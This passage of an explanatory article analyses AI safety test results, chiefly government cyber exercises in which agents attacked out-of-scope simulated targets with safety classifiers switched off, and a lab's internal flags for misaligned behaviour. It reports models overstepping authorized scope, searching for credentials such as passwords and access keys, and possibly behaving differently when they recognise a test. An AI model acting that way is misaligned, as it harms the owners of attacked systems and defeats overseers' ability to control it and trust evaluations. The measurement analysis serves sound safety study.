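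The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such breaches in cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI reports that the agents' instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another lab. The count can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs. The software developer Simon Willison points out that AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous cyber activity and had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI cautioned that these configurations did not reflect ordinary public deployments.

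*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in a later AISI test, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, again with the classifiers off.

OpenAI, however, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, each in 54,218 tasks. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it had more for searching for credentials, such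 as passwords and access keys.

Both sets of results can be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI's simulation estimates how often serious problems arise across a broad mix of coding work. AISI's test estimates what a model does in one kind of situation with a safeguard removed. The two quantities are related by a simple product:

frequency in use = share of tasks in which the situation arises × rate of unauthorized action when it does

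If a situation like AISI's arose in one task in 1,000, and the 29.2% rate still held, there would be about one unauthorized attack per 3,400 tasks. If it arose in one task in 100,000, there would be about one per 340,000. We can't tell from the AISI result which frequency is closer to the truth, and the attack rate may be lower than 29.2% when the classifiers are on.

OpenAI's figure is closer to how often flagged behaviour occurs in actual use, but only for work like its own staff's. A company that gives the agent other tools and permissions would have a different rate. The flags also include only what OpenAI's checks caught, and OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment results are limited by evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable than either rate, since both models faced the same kind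 of tasks. Even a rate of one in 1,600 would produce about six flags a day at a company that ran 10,000 tasks daily.

A developer can act on a failure before knowing how often it would occur in use. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. By that account, a failure in one category was enough to stop a release, as under the shop's rule for refunds. Such a failure shows that a model can overstep its limits under the conditions tested. A clean result would be weaker evidence of safety, because a few hundred runs can easily miss a rare breach.
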